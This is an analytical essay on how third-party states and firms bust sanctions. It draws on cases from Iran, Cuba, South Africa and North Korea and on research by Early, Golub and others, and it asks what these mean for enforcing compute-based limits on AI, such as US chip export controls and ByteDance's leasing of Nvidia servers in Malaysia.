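# Sanctions busting by third-party states and firms as a threat to enforcing limits on AI

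## Sanctions, third parties and limits on AI

Sanctions busting happens when an outside state or firm uses trade, aid or services to replace what sanctions deny their target. Something similar happens in the AI industry. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in February 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, began leasing servers with Nvidia's H100 chips in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In March 2026 Tanna and Christy of Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies planned to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips there. Nvidia responded that the export rules are designed to allow such clouds.

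A developer that a future AI agreement tried to stop could seek the same kind of help, by buying chips or time on chips from a state or company outside the agreement. The agreement could then fail even if it bound every country that signed it. Most of the evidence on how third parties behave, like the vocabulary for describing it, comes from older sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia.

The state or group that imposes sanctions is the sender, the party whose access it restricts is the target, and everyone else is a third party. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 sanctions programmes in place in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. The United States accounts for almost half of the active cases in most years, so third parties are very often outsiders to an American dispute.

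Third parties help the targets of sanctions for political or commercial reasons, a distinction the political scientist Bryan Early draws in *Busted Sanctions*. A black knight is a government that helps for political reasons, often at its own expense, as the Soviet Union did when it spent money to keep Cuba afloat. A commercial sanctions buster is a firm that trades with a target because sanctions make the business lucrative, as Dubai's merchants have done with Iran, or a state that shelters such firms. Early found that even one commercial sanctions buster can sharply lower the odds that US sanctions succeed.

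### Coercion and denial

Early defines economic sanctions as restrictions that policy makers place on commerce to compel a change in someone's behaviour. Sanctions in this sense are an attempt at coercion, and the sender can lift them once the target meets its demand. Other restrictions carry no demand and are an attempt at denial. A government that refuses to export centrifuge parts or AI chips, for example, may only want to keep them out of the buyer's hands, whatever the buyer promises.

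Coercive sanctions work through economic pain, so a third party can undo them with almost any trade that makes the pain bearable. Sanctions meant to deny a target a particular good fail if the target gets enough of it. Dubai's trade with Iran undermined sanctions in both ways. When Early visited in 2005, he saw scores of dhows stacked high with American products bound for Iran, and such cargoes eased the economic pain of the US embargo. The A. Q. Khan network, which also used Dubai as a hub in the early 2000s, sold nuclear technology, so its shipments mattered for their contents rather than their dollar value.

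AI chips fall somewhere between consumer goods and centrifuge parts. A large AI project needs tens of thousands of them, so a few smuggled crates change little, and an embargo can partly succeed by reducing the number of chips the project gets, delaying them, or raising their price. The usual statistics on sanctions are therefore of limited use for AI. Early cites success rates of around 23 to 34 percent for economic sanctions, but those figures mostly measure whether the target conceded, and a chip embargo can work without any concession.

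Many measures have both aims. UN sanctions on North Korea, for example, withhold inputs to nuclear weapons and press the government to give the weapons up.

### How a rule reaches someone outside the dispute

A state can enforce its laws against its own nationals and against conduct on its own territory. Most sanctions apply only within those limits. Gordon (2025), in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, calls them primary sanctions. The sender has no jurisdiction over the target, so it forbids those under its jurisdiction to deal with the target. A US primary sanction on Iran binds American companies but leaves most Chinese or Emirati ones free to trade. The sanction weakens as the target finds new partners among the companies it doesn't bind.

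The United States has several ways to enforce its sanctions abroad. Its agencies pursue foreign companies whose business has some link to the country, such as a foreign bank that routes a transfer through a correspondent bank in New York. It also threatens secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for dealing with a target even when the deal has no American link. In such a case, Washington bars Americans from dealing with the foreign bank rather than prosecuting it, and the bank loses access to the US financial system. Gordon adds that the US threatens these sanctions more than it imposes them. The Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020 provides for sanctions on banks that do significant business with sanctioned officials, but by November 2024 the US Treasury had not named any.

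US export controls still apply to a good after it leaves the United States. The 2018 statute that underlies them covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers (changes of user or use within a country), as summarised in a Federal Register notice (2025). A Singaporean company that sends a controlled Nvidia server on to China without the required licence therefore breaks American law, even if no American takes part. But a company that kept the server in Malaysia and let a Chinese customer log in shipped nothing, so the controls did not cover this until the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

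The UN Security Council can require every state to apply the same sanctions, which no single sender can do. Felbermayr and colleagues count only 26 UN cases in 2023, but those bind all UN members. Gordon points out that universal sanctions would leave no jurisdictional gaps if all members carried them out faithfully. That is hard to ensure, because the UN has no customs service and cannot fine a trading company. Each government has to write the sanctions into its own law and have its own officials inspect ships and freeze accounts. Any permanent member of the Council can also veto sanctions, which is why those imposed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine came from a coalition led by the US, the EU and the UK.

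Companies with a lot to lose in the United States often avoid trade that the law permits, and some of that trade then goes to companies with less to lose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lifted many secondary sanctions. In May 2016 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, met European banks to encourage them to do business there, but few did. Gordon attributes this to the more than $15 billion in penalties that US agencies had collected from financial institutions in the preceding years, including $8.9 billion from BNP Paribas, and to the American primary sanctions still in force.

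### What "busting" covers

Officials and journalists use words like "busting" and "evasion" for conduct that differs considerably in law. Sometimes a company breaks a rule that binds it. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, of doing this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press article, that Singapore's government has said it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

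In other cases a government accepts a rule but does not enforce it. It leaves cargoes uninspected or lets a front company keep its bank account, without any official deciding to defy the rule. Sometimes a state that never joined the sanctions keeps trading, as India has done by buying Russian oil since 2022. Turkey did the same in 2012, when Iran sold it natural gas for lira and spent the lira on gold, a trade that international sanctions did not cover at the time. According to Early, much sanctions-busting trade is legal, though it goes against the spirit of the sanctions.

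These differences determine how a sender can respond. Prosecutors can go after a smuggler. A negligent government needs monitoring, help with its customs work, or pressure. Where the trade is lawful, there is no offence to punish, so the sender has to persuade the third party to join the sanctions, threaten it with secondary sanctions, or rewrite the rule. Trade that is legal in the third country may still break the sender's law. US prosecutors, for example, can charge a Dubai trading company for re-exporting some American goods to Iran even if the sale is legal in Dubai.

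Aolani told Reuters that it followed all applicable export control rules, and nothing in the published reports contradicts that. On those facts, its lease to ByteDance was lawful, but it still let a Chinese developer use chips that the United States barred anyone from shipping to China.

### Compute as the point of control

An AI limit is a rule, agreed or imposed, that caps or forbids some AI development. Enforcers need something they can count. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is harder to hide than data and algorithms, which developers can copy at almost no cost, or skilled people, who can change employers. It depends on advanced chips, which very few companies can design or manufacture. Other companies build the chips into servers, install the servers in data centres with large supplies of power and cooling, and often rent out the capacity as a cloud service.

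Reuters reported that the Malaysian plan involved about 500 computing systems and more than $2.5 billion, or roughly $5 million per 72-chip system. Purchases of that size are hard to hide from the manufacturer, the electricity supplier and the local authorities. But a third party can start small. Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware when it planned this expansion.

Chips and computing power are harder to control further down the supply chain. The chip maker knows its first customer and the data centre operator knows its tenant, but the tenant may be renting on behalf of someone else. A sanctioned AI project (a developer or state programme that an AI limit bars from obtaining these inputs) could try to buy or rent them at any of these stages.

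Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the 36,000 B200s equal around 80,000 H100e. The conversion is rough because the ratio changes with the numerical precision of the calculation and leaves out memory and networking, which affect how well thousands of chips work together.

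### Mirror statistics

Each shipment of physical goods should appear in customs records twice, once as an export and once as an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Suppose country A records $500 million of servers sold to country C. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, so if these add 5 percent, C should record about $525 million. If C records only $315 million, $210 million worth of servers is missing from its import records. If A records no sales to a sanctioned country T, but T records $210 million of servers from A, the goods probably passed through C on their way to T.

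Sanctioned states often stop publishing trade figures, leaving analysts with only the trading partners' figures. Analysts can still look for sudden jumps in these. According to Early, Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July 2012 to $1.9 billion in August, after bad publicity about direct shipments to Iran led traders to look for another route.

A gap between export and import figures is a reason to investigate, but it is far from proof of smuggling. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently, or disagree about who the trading partner is when cargo passes through a port like Singapore. Broad customs categories can group servers containing AI chips with ordinary ones. Smuggling may also leave no gap if the goods are mislabelled the same way at both ends, and rented compute never appears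 in the figures because no goods cross a border.

### Limits on AI in December 2026

No international limit on AI development is in force. AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and legislators and researchers have proposed bans and treaties, some of which would cap the compute a developer may use for training. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have mostly agreed to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports their agreement of September 2026, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports another in November. Neither agreement restricts what anyone may build. The two leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved at the November meeting in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

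The nearest working example is therefore one country's rules, the US controls on chips. Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered licences for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case under strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so the controls are not a total ban. Tang describes their purpose as keeping an American edge over China. Because they don't cap what American developers do, they are also not a limit on AI in the sense above.

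China disputes the legitimacy of US chip restrictions altogether. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, and of long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry objected that the United States interferes in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had already said in June, before the November rule, that China had consistently opposed such measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

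The US Commerce Department responds that the rule stops buyers from getting round existing restrictions on sensitive technology. That does not settle the charge about motive, since Tang explains the rule's purpose in terms of rivalry. On jurisdiction, Gordon describes sanctions on people with little or no tie to the country imposing them as highly controversial, although US federal courts have upheld the American practice of pursuing foreign companies whose dealings have a US connection. China does not object to sanctions in principle; Felbermayr and colleagues list 47 countries under Chinese sanctions in 2023.

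"Coercion" describes US treatment of third countries better than its treatment of China. The controls on China mainly deny it access to AI chips, while the November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Malaysia has complied so far. Its government says data centres must follow the US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and has been preparing an advisory for operators (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). A government can comply to protect its supply of chips without thinking the rule is fair.

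The chip controls are good evidence of how servers and computing time reach a buyer through other countries, and of how much of that investigators catch, but they are poor evidence of how third parties would treat a limit they had helped to write. A Malaysian company that hosts ByteDance reduces the United States' lead in AI. A company that hosted an AI project banned as dangerous might be putting its own country at risk. It might refuse for that reason, or it might doubt the danger and take the money. UN sanctions on North Korea are a closer comparison because they bind all UN members, but much of the forbidden trade is in coal and oil, and a cargo of coal is much easier to replace than a data centre.

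## Why third parties break sanctions, and how much it matters

A country under sanctions loses some of its suppliers and customers at once, and its firms have to replace them quickly. Early (2015) argues in *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies* that firms in other countries that bust the sanctions exploit this by charging the target's firms more for imports and paying them less for exports. This worsens the target's terms of trade, the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys.

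Suppose a country used to sell a tonne of metal for $100 and buy a pump for $100. Under sanctions, a foreign trader pays it $90 for the metal and charges it $115 for the pump, so the country has to export about 28 percent more metal for each pump. The trader resells the metal and buys the pump elsewhere at the usual $100, making $25 on the two deals before accounting for transport costs and the risk of punishment.

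That premium attracts firms, which gather where they can earn it at the lowest cost. A good location might have a port near the target, merchants who already know its buyers, relaxed customs rules and a government that the sender is reluctant to punish. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early adds that the target's firms also prefer to concentrate their business, because maintaining a few strong relationships costs less than searching the world for partners.

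The political scientists Barry and Kleinberg argued in 2015 that companies in sanctioning countries shift their investments to third-party states that bust the sanctions. According to *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes on this research, this lets the companies keep a share of the profits without investing in the target itself, which would risk nationalisation by the target's government or blacklisting by their own.

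The third party's government is the last to get involved. It doesn't organise or pay for the trade, but the trade enriches firms whose support the government needs, so it keeps the ports open and shields the firms from the sender's demands. It may do this even if it sympathises with the sender. Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany all had limited sanctions of their own on South Africa in the late 1980s, but Early counts each as a sanctions buster for several of those years, because each was a major trading partner whose trade with South Africa grew considerably after the US imposed its sanctions.

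The sender is also at a disadvantage in the competition for third parties, because a target can get by with a few helpful countries while the sender has to win over nearly all the countries that could help. If the sender forces one country to stop, others may take over the business. Each country the sender wins over adds only a little to the pressure on the target, which may be too little to justify coercing a friendly government.

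The premium doesn't always draw in more trade, because sanctions can also disrupt a target's business with countries outside the dispute. *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting* (Golub 2020) reviews several studies of this. Caruso (2003) found that moderate US sanctions raised the target's trade with the other G7 countries, while severe sanctions lowered it. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (2007) found that US sanctions often reduced a target's trade with third parties, but that it rose in almost as many cases.

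### Dubai and Iran

The United Arab Emirates became Iran's most important commercial sanctions buster, and Early finds overwhelming evidence that profit drove this trade. Dubai lies across the Gulf from Iran, its merchants had traded there long before the sanctions, and its government left business largely alone. When the US tightened its sanctions during the 1990s, many American and Iranian firms went to Dubai to keep trading with each other. Early concludes that the tighter rules mostly increased Emirati profits and put little extra pressure on Iran, as one would expect if sanctions create a premium.

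In 1994 the UAE also formed a military alliance with the United States. Its trade with Iran then grew faster, and Early argues that the alliance gave the UAE political cover. This is plausible, since Washington now risked losing a military partnership if it punished the UAE. But the alliance and the tighter sanctions came at around the same time, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each contributed to the growth.

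Turkey's gold trade with Iran in 2012 shows how quickly a sanctions-busting hub can adapt. That spring the EU cut Iran off from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that most banks use for international payments, so Iran could no longer easily bring home its earnings from selling gas to Turkey. It spent them on gold instead. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July, before the trade moved to Dubai in August.

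Turkey sent 36 tons of gold to the UAE that month, 82 percent of its total gold exports. Emirati customs rules let a traveller bring in up to 50 kilograms per visit, worth up to $2.6 million, so the shipments required at least 720 trips. Reuters reported that most couriers put the gold in their hand luggage. Gold worth $1.45 billion left through the customs office at the passenger lounge of Istanbul's Atatürk airport. The last leg, to Iran, was easy to hide because more than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated in Dubai and over 200 ships left for Iran every day.

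The couriers stayed within Emirati law, so the United States had to change its own rules by adopting new sanctions on those who traded precious metals with Iran. These sanctions curbed Turkey's role in 2013. By late 2014, Early also credited the United States with winning at least some cooperation from the UAE. A government's protection of its traders can therefore weaken, though in this case it had lasted for most of thirty years.

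### Soviet and Venezuelan aid to Cuba

A black knight faces the opposite financial incentive, because aid costs money. Early therefore expects a government to give aid only if it has a strong political reason to defeat the sanctions, it has money to spare, and ordinary trade can't keep the target going. If trade could, the government would do better to let its merchants profit from it. Even when all these conditions hold, the government may decline to give aid, so the target's leaders usually have to court it.

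The Soviet Union gave Cuba massive aid after the United States imposed sanctions in 1960. Venezuela became a patron of Cuba after electing Hugo Chávez in 1998. Both governments opposed Washington ideologically and had resources to spend, and neither could have sustained Cuba through profitable trade. Fidel Castro actively sought their support, and Chávez publicised his. China also helped Cuba during the Cold War under the same conditions, but its later aid accompanied growing commercial trade. Early therefore revised his theory to allow for governments that combine aid and trade.

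These cases fit the theory well, but Early chose them because the aid had happened, so they can't show how many governments had the motive and the money to help Cuba but didn't.

Aid and trade also help different groups in the target country. Trade mainly helps firms and consumers, who pay a premium for it. Most aid goes through the government, which can use it to compensate people hurt by the sanctions or to reward loyal supporters. Cuba's trading partners, which included Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France, far outnumbered its patrons, but Early considers the patrons' support essential to its long resistance.

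A government that depends on foreign aid is vulnerable if its patron withdraws. Cuba lost Soviet support when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, years before Chávez took office in Venezuela. Castro's government survived the years between the two patrons, so even the loss of a major patron doesn't guarantee that sanctions will succeed.

### Why allies of the United States break its sanctions

Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all traded with Cuba while they were US allies. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (2009), Early used 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 to compare two explanations of who becomes a sanctions buster. Realists expect countries to act on alliances and the balance of power, while a liberal theory of international relations puts more weight on commercial interests. Early found strong support for the commercial explanation, according to PoliSciData's *Allies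 Are More Likely to Bust Sanctions, New Analysis Shows*. Against expectations, he also found that the sender's close allies were more likely than other countries to help the target.

Early (2012), in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States*, argues that a US ally's response to sanctions depends on how much it trades with the target. An ally with little trade to lose will join the sanctions to please Washington, but its help is also what the United States needs least. An ally with a lot to lose can keep trading and rely on the alliance for protection, because the United States would put military cooperation at risk by punishing it. That protection gives firms a reason to choose the ally as a safe place to do business with the target.

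Allies might simply trade more with everyone, however, including countries under sanctions. Golub therefore tested whether a defence pact with the United States made a bigger difference to a country's trade with the target while sanctions were in force. He used data on 122 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2006, with 71 targets and 199 third parties. His gravity model, a standard tool for predicting trade from the size of two economies and the barriers between them, has roughly this form:

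expected trade = exp(a × pact + b × sanctions + c × pact × sanctions + other terms)

Here "pact" is 1 if the third party has a defence pact with the United States and 0 otherwise, and "sanctions" is 1 in years when the target is under US sanctions and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *a* measures the pact's normal effect on trade, and *c* any extra effect during sanctions. Golub also let both effects vary with the third party's dependence on trade with the target, and he compared each pair of countries with itself over time.

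He found an extra effect for 1992 to 2006 but none during the Cold War. For a country that did 1 percent of its trade with the target, a US pact was associated with about 24 percent more trade with the target in normal years and about 42 percent more under sanctions. The difference was larger for exports to the target, at about 17 percent more in normal years and 49 percent more under sanctions. The result for exports also held in an alternative version of the model, but the result for total trade did not.

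The Cold War result raises doubts about Early's 2009 study, which covered only that period. But Early tried to identify individual countries that became major sanctions busters, while Golub estimated average changes in trade across thousands of pairs of countries, which could hide a few large hubs. Still, the evidence that allies are more likely to break US sanctions is considerably stronger for the years after the Cold War than for the Cold War itself.

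Golub found no sign that the target's own allies used trade to help it. During the Cold War, they traded less with it than usual once the United States imposed sanctions. His trade figures leave out aid, though, so they would miss much of what a black knight does. He also found that, after the Cold War, countries that were weak compared with the United States traded more than usual with its targets, so American power alone evidently didn't deter them.

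### Measuring the damage

Researchers long struggled to find a statistical effect of sanctions busting. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott published the first large dataset on sanctions in 1985, with 103 cases since 1914. Its yes-or-no variable for help from black knights was "yes" if any country gave the target significant assistance at any point. The variable didn't record how much help arrived, when it came or how many countries gave it, so one year of aid could count the same as three decades. It also left out traders who helped only for profit. Most studies that used the variable found no effect on whether sanctions succeeded, although Lektzian and Souva (2007) did find one.

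McLean and Whang (2010) looked at trade instead. They found that sanctions were more likely to succeed if the target's main trading partners reduced their trade with it, but that gaining new leading partners made no difference. This result counts against Early's account of commercial busters. Early objects that their measures, like the older indicator, stayed fixed for each sanctions episode, while a target's trade can change a lot from year to year.

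*Unmasking the Black Knights* (2011), which PoliSciData's *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In* credits to Early and Robert Spice, studied 96 episodes of US sanctions using measures that varied over time. PoliSciData gives the period as 1950–2006, while Early's book gives 1950–2002 for its 96 cases. A sanctions episode can end because the target concedes or because the sender gives up, and the study used competing-risks survival analysis to estimate separately how a factor changes the chance of each outcome.

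The old black-knight indicator still showed no effect by itself, but sanctions were much less likely to succeed when politically motivated helpers and commercial busters were active together. For example, a black knight may keep a government solvent while traders supply the goods it buys.

The 2011 study identified commercial busters using a 5 percent cut-off and a three-year running average. The lecturer in *Sanctions Enforcement* questions both choices, because a different cut-off or averaging period would change which countries count as busters and might change the result.

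Early's later work on US sanctions from 1950 to 2002 found that trade and aid also had separate effects. He replaced the search for individual patrons with the total official development assistance that a target received in a given year. His essay for Cato Unbound reports these estimates:

| Situation in a given year | Chance that the target concedes | Chance that the US gives up |
|---|---:|---:|
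| At least one commercial sanctions buster | 30% lower | 7% higher |
| Modest rise in aid, around $230 million | About 9% lower | 41% higher |
| Modest fall in aid | 9% higher | 30% lower |

The percentages appear to be relative changes, and the essay gives no underlying rates. A 30 percent reduction would lower a 5 percent annual chance of success to 3.5 percent. The 5 percent rate is illustrative but plausible, since about a third of the US efforts in Early's data succeeded and the failures lasted almost nine years on average. At these rates, if the United States never gave up, sanctions would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding within ten years without a commercial buster and about 30 percent with one.

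The true chance that a target will concede also changes over time. By Early's estimates, it is highest between the fourth and tenth years of sanctions for a target with no outside support. The effect of sanctions busting shrinks after that, mainly because sanctions that have lasted so long rarely succeed anyway.

The aid figures are weaker evidence about black knights than they may seem, because the OECD's standard statistics on official development assistance largely leave out aid from the Soviet Union, China and Venezuela. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, so a fall in recorded aid may well mean that Western donors have joined the pressure on the target. The estimates support the claim that outside money helps governments resist sanctions, but they don't isolate money given for that purpose.

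### Does sanctions busting cause the failures?

Traders may choose targets that were unlikely to concede anyway. A firm that opens an office in Dubai to serve Iran needs the sanctions to last long enough for it to recover the cost, so it has little reason to invest if it expects Iran to concede within a year. Commercial busters would then appear mostly where sanctions were already failing, and the statistics would exaggerate the harm they do.

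In Early's second column, the United States was slightly more likely to give up when traders were present. This is some evidence that traders weren't only picking disputes that were going to last, because then both ways of ending the sanctions should have been less likely. The result fits a real effect of the trade, but it also fits traders who are good at spotting targets that will eventually win. Measuring the trade year by year shows whether the trade or the outcome came first, but it can't rule out that traders acted on the outcome they expected.

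Senders also choose their cases, and they may avoid disputes where a rival is ready to help the target. *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (Wei, 2023) models this as a game between a sender and a third party. The sender first decides whether to impose sanctions. If it does, the third party decides whether to break them, and the sender then decides whether to enforce them against the third party.

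In a simplified version of the game, imposing and enforcing sanctions is worth *pV − E − G* to the sender. *V* is the value of changing the target's policy, and *p* is the chance of doing so, which falls if the third party breaks the sanctions. *E* is what the sender loses by keeping up the sanctions. *G* is a geopolitical loss, such as influence over the target that passes to a rival. The sender loses *D* through criticism at home if it does nothing, and *N* in credibility if it imposes sanctions without enforcing them.

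Suppose *V* is 10, *E* is 2, *D* is 1 and *N* is 1.5, and sanctions busting reduces *p* from 0.5 to 0.3. Without a buster, the sender expects to gain 3 by enforcing sanctions. If the buster is a merchant state with no geopolitical ambitions, *G* is 0 and the sender still expects to gain 1, so it enforces them. If the buster is a rival and *G* is 3, the sender expects to lose 2 by enforcing, so it does better to do nothing and lose 1. But if pressure at home then raises *D* to 4, its best choice is to announce sanctions and not enforce them, because it then loses only 1.5.

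Under these assumptions, a dataset of sanctions would include the dispute with the merchant state, but it would either omit the dispute with the rival or record it as a sanction that the sender didn't seriously try to enforce. Black knights may therefore look rare partly because senders avoid provoking them, and statistics based on the sanctions that went ahead could understate how much politically motivated third parties matter.

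Wei illustrates the point with two decisions by Japan. Japan cut aid to India after India's nuclear tests in 1998, which China had strongly criticised, and China was unlikely to step in. After Myanmar's military coup in 2021, Japan paused talks on new aid but declined to impose sanctions. China had a strong interest in expanding its influence there. The US response to the Tiananmen killings of 1989 is an earlier example of unenforced sanctions. President George H. W. Bush imposed them under pressure from Congress and the public, but he feared that the Soviet Union would gain from a rift with China, and he sent a secret envoy to tell Beijing that he was reluctant to enforce them. Wei offers the Japanese cases as illustrations rather than tests, and governments had other reasons for their choices.

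The model also implies that third parties are less likely to break sanctions over an issue the sender treats as vital than over one it treats as a minor bargaining position, because they expect more determined enforcement.

Early and Cilizoglu (2020), in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, point out that the most easily persuaded governments concede when threatened and are never sanctioned. The low success rate of sanctions is therefore partly due to the difficulty of the cases that remain, and third parties are not to blame for all of it.

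Bapat and Kwon (2015) reached a related conclusion from a model of the sender's own firms. If the sender and target trade very little, breaking off the trade gives the sender no leverage. If they trade a lot, the sender's firms have so much to lose that they ignore the rules. Sanctions work best between these extremes, but there the target knows it is vulnerable and tends to concede to a threat, so governments end up imposing sanctions where they are least likely to work. In the model, sanctions often fail even when no third-party government is involved, because the sender can't fully control its own companies.

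### How far the findings apply

Early's and Golub's estimates cover only sanctions imposed by the United States. The United States has more military allies than most countries that impose sanctions, so more governments can rely on an alliance to protect them if they break its sanctions, but it also has far more power to punish foreign banks. The results might be quite different for sanctions imposed by a small country or by a coalition that included most of the world's economies.

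The data also end before the United States made its heaviest use of that financial power. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer in the same issue of Cato Unbound, argued that US sanctions changed in 2005, when Washington began to exploit other countries' dependence on American finance and technology. Lorber still doubted that the new methods would change the targets' policies. Early and Cilizoglu acknowledge that most research rests on twentieth-century cases and that scholars know too little about financial sanctions. Traders can get around financial sanctions too, as the gold couriers did in 2012.

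Secondary sanctions give a sender an alternative to bargaining with third parties. In another of Wei's models, a sender uses them when a third party's cooperation would add a lot of pressure but the concessions needed to win it are too large. However, the threat strains relations with the third party even if it complies, and if it doesn't comply, the sender has to punish it or lose credibility. This helps explain why the United States has sometimes tolerated trade by its allies that it had the power to punish.

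All of these success rates concern political concessions. Many researchers count the sanctions on apartheid South Africa as a success, even though four of its major trading partners increased their business with it. Early suggests that the trade may have helped the government hold out for longer. If so, sanctions busting delayed the outcome, and timing could matter as much as the outcome itself when a restriction is meant to gain time.

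Early's method would also miss most of the trade that matters to an embargo on AI chips. It counts a country as a commercial buster only if it is a major trading partner of the target, and the four it counted for South Africa each accounted for at least 5 percent of that country's total trade. China's foreign trade exceeds $6 trillion a year, so 5 percent would be more than $300 billion. The planned Malaysian data centre for ByteDance would hold about 36,000 advanced chips, but its value of about $2.5 billion is less than 1 percent of that threshold.

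## How governments leave UN sanctions on North Korea unenforced

Dubai's merchants could trade with Iran because US sanctions mostly didn't bind them. UN sanctions, however, bind every member state, so a government that lets its companies trade forbidden goods with North Korea is breaking a legal duty. China and Russia, which matter most to North Korea's trade, voted for all ten resolutions that created that duty.

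The Security Council adopted those resolutions between October 2006, when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon, and December 2017. The early ones dealt mainly with weapons, nuclear and missile equipment, and luxury goods. The 2016 and 2017 resolutions also targeted the country's income. They banned its exports of coal, seafood and textiles, capped its oil imports and required other governments to send its workers home. In a briefing published by the United Nations (2024), the chair of the sanctions committee called these the most comprehensive UN sanctions in place and acknowledged that they require a lot from member states.

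### From a resolution to a customs officer

UN sanctions take effect only through each member state's own laws and officials. After the Security Council banned North Korean coal in August 2017, for example, each government had to make importing it an offence and give officials the power to confiscate it. The customs service then had to tell its officers what to look for, and an officer at a port had to check a ship's papers and decide whether to believe the certificate of origin.

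Enforcement can fail even in a country with strong reasons to enforce the rule. In August 2018, after a ten-month investigation, South Korea's customs service announced that three companies had imported about 35,000 tonnes of North Korean coal in 2017, using papers that gave its origin as Russia. Ships had taken the coal to Russian ports, and other ships had carried it from there to South Korea.

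The resolutions also ask each government to report on what it has done, usually within 90 days. The reports go to the 1718 Committee, which is named after the first sanctions resolution and includes all 15 Council members. The Committee can blacklist people, companies and ships, and it grants exemptions. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to support the Committee, and the Secretary-General appointed its eight members. The Panel analysed reports of violations, suggested improvements and identified candidates for the blacklist, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. By custom its members included nationals of all five permanent Council members, so Chinese and Russian experts worked on findings about their own countries.

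The Panel couldn't search a ship, force a bank to hand over records or fine anyone. It sent its evidence to governments and companies and asked them for an explanation. Twice a year it reported its findings and any replies. Its main leverage was embarrassment, which works best on governments that want a reputation for obeying the rules.

### What the Panel found

In February 2017, almost a year after the Council had greatly widened the sanctions, the Panel found that well over half of the UN's members had not even submitted the required reports on how they were carrying out the new measures. Many of the submitted reports had little detail. The most likely cause is weak capacity, because many of the governments that did not report were small or poor and had few officials to spare for a country they barely traded with. China and Russia did submit reports, so submitting one did not prove that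 a government was enforcing the sanctions.

Since 2018, North Korea may import no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil products a year. Suppliers must report their sales to the UN sanctions committee, which keeps a running total. The total is accurate only if suppliers report honestly. In its last report, the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korean tankers had made 87 delivery runs by the end of September 2023, probably bringing in two or three times the annual limit, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024). It was the sixth year in a row that North Korea had likely broken the cap.

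The estimate is a range because observers can count tankers but can't see how full they are. In earlier years, China and Russia used that uncertainty to argue that the Committee needed more evidence before it could declare the cap reached and tell suppliers to stop. According to 38 North, 55 states called for action over the breaches, but China and Russia blocked it. The two countries could have settled the doubt about their own sales by publishing full figures, so unwillingness to enforce the cap explains the failure better than a lack of capacity does.

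Much of the oil reached North Korea through foreign tankers that pumped it to North Korean ones in open water, often with their tracking systems off. The Panel's March 2019 report described a transfer of more than 57,000 barrels, worth about $5.7 million and equal to more than 11 percent of the annual cap. It involved a tanker called the *Yuk Tung* that was broadcasting another ship's identity. The motive was profit, and the disguise could also fool the banks and insurers the trade relied on. Nearby governments could photograph such a transfer, but on the high seas they normally need the consent of the country where a ship is registered before they can board it.

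Some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee, and registries that make few checks attract more customers. In August 2016, Egypt stopped the *Jie Shun*, which had sailed from North Korea with a North Korean crew, under a Cambodian flag. Inspectors found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a load of iron ore. The UN Panel of Experts called it the largest ammunition seizure in the history of the sanctions. Cambodia's registry had an incentive to take the fee and little capacity to check who controlled the ship. Cambodia stopped registering foreign ships that year, which suggests that a government with little at stake will give up this business under pressure.

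North Korea exported about 3.7 million tonnes of coal between January and August 2019, according to one government's estimate, which the Panel published in March 2020. North Korean ships transferred some 2.8 million tonnes of it to Chinese barges, which took it to ports in China. The Chinese buyers profited, but their government could have done much more to stop them, as it showed in 2017 when it chose to act and all but ended the open coal trade.

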